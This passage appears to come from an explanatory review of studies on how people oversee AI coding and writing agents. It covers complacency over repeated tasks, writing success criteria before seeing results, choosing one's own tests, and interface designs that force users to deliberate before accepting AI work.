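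Good results can also make people check less. In the interviews that preceded the Python experiment, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) looked for a similar change in 56 people, mostly computer science students. Participants judged an AI system's answers about seven short videos and said after each one how they would use the system for a similar task. In 59% of the 392 responses, they chose to use the system and check its output independently.

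Chiatti and colleagues found that the odds of participants choosing a more hands-off option rose by 22% with each further task, even after accounting for how much participants trusted the system. They regard this trend as exploratory, and it concerns only what people intended to do. Actual checking could decline faster because, unlike intending to check, it takes effort.

### Deciding in advance what will count as success

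People may check an agent's work better if they decide what a correct result has to do before they see it. They then have specific points to examine, and the finished work can't influence which ones they choose.

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested a demanding version of this habit with 72 people who had studied how to write software requirements. Participants used ChatGPT, a chat model rather than an agent, to write a Python program that suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could meet a set of requests. One group started right away. Another first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third had to go further and state what must always hold, what the program must never do, how it should handle unusual cases and how it should choose between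 equally valid results.

The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Compared with writing no specification, using the short template reduced failures by 8.7% and using the full one reduced them by 47.2%. People who wrote no specification or used the short template overestimated how well their code would do by about 23 percentage points. Those who wrote the full specification produced better code but were more cautious about it, perhaps because they had just listed many ways it could go wrong.

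The hidden tests probably favored the full template, because the researchers sorted the tests into categories, such as constraints, unusual cases and tie-breaking, that closely match its headings. A user who doesn't know which categories matter might gain less. Filling in the template's nine headings is also a lot of preparation for a program that took less than an hour to write. The benefits were less clear after the requirements changed, when more of the programs with full specifications broke something that had worked before, although each lost less.

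Writing down criteria helps only if the user returns to them at the end. *AppLooper* (2026) describes a system that enforces this when an agent builds an app. Users must try each listed function and mark it as passed or failed before they can approve a version, and any later change cancels the approval. Users without such a system could keep their own short checklist. For the login repair, it might include checking that a valid password works, a wrong one fails and an expired one leads to the reset page.

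### Running one's own tests

Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct. The experiments suggest that relying on tests in this way is safe only if they cover the likely faults. Everyone in the study by Onagh and Nayebi wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their program passed them, yet two of the three groups greatly overestimated their code. Participants were allowed to use ChatGPT to write both the program and the tests, so a misunderstanding could easily have affected both.

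A well-chosen test is much more useful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks (74%) in which they had produced evidence that could expose it, and in only 2 of the other 36 (6%). Skilled programmers probably chose better tests and also interpreted the results better, so testing doesn't explain the whole difference. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said capitals shouldn't matter. "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed," the participant said.

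A user can apply the same method by picking a requirement that the existing checks leave out and working out the right answer before running the code. This doesn't have to make reviewing more tiring. In the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues, tests made the work feel less demanding, though the system proposed them rather than the participants.

### Interfaces that force deliberation

Software can also require people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by making them give a reason first. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people. Forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI, which explanations had failed to do, but didn't eliminate it. They also made the system less pleasant to use, so a company that judged them only by satisfaction scores might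 remove the ones that worked.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested mandatory questions on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. A second had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth answered no extra questions.

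Participants who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only clear one, so neither kind of question was clearly better than none.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with this result. In that analysis, the odds of judging a draft accurately were less than half as high for people who identified assumptions as for people who answered no questions. Drafts with errors also appeared easier to judge than drafts without them, the reverse of the earlier result. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards, but the paper doesn't explain the conflict. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that either kind of question helps.

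Participants rated the combination of both kinds of questions as the most helpful, although it didn't clearly improve their judgments. The extra questions didn't significantly increase their overall workload.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 24 people using chatbots for writing, found that every design that slowed users down increased their workload compared with ordinary ChatGPT. Many of the designs felt more demanding than writing without AI, which would remove much of the reason to delegate.

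*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends interrupting users when they are about to accept the work, rather than slowing every task equally. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past a required question, much as pilots can recite a checklist without looking. A required action would be harder to fake than a required comment. For example, before releasing the login repair, the software could make the user enter a wrong password and record whether the page rejected it.
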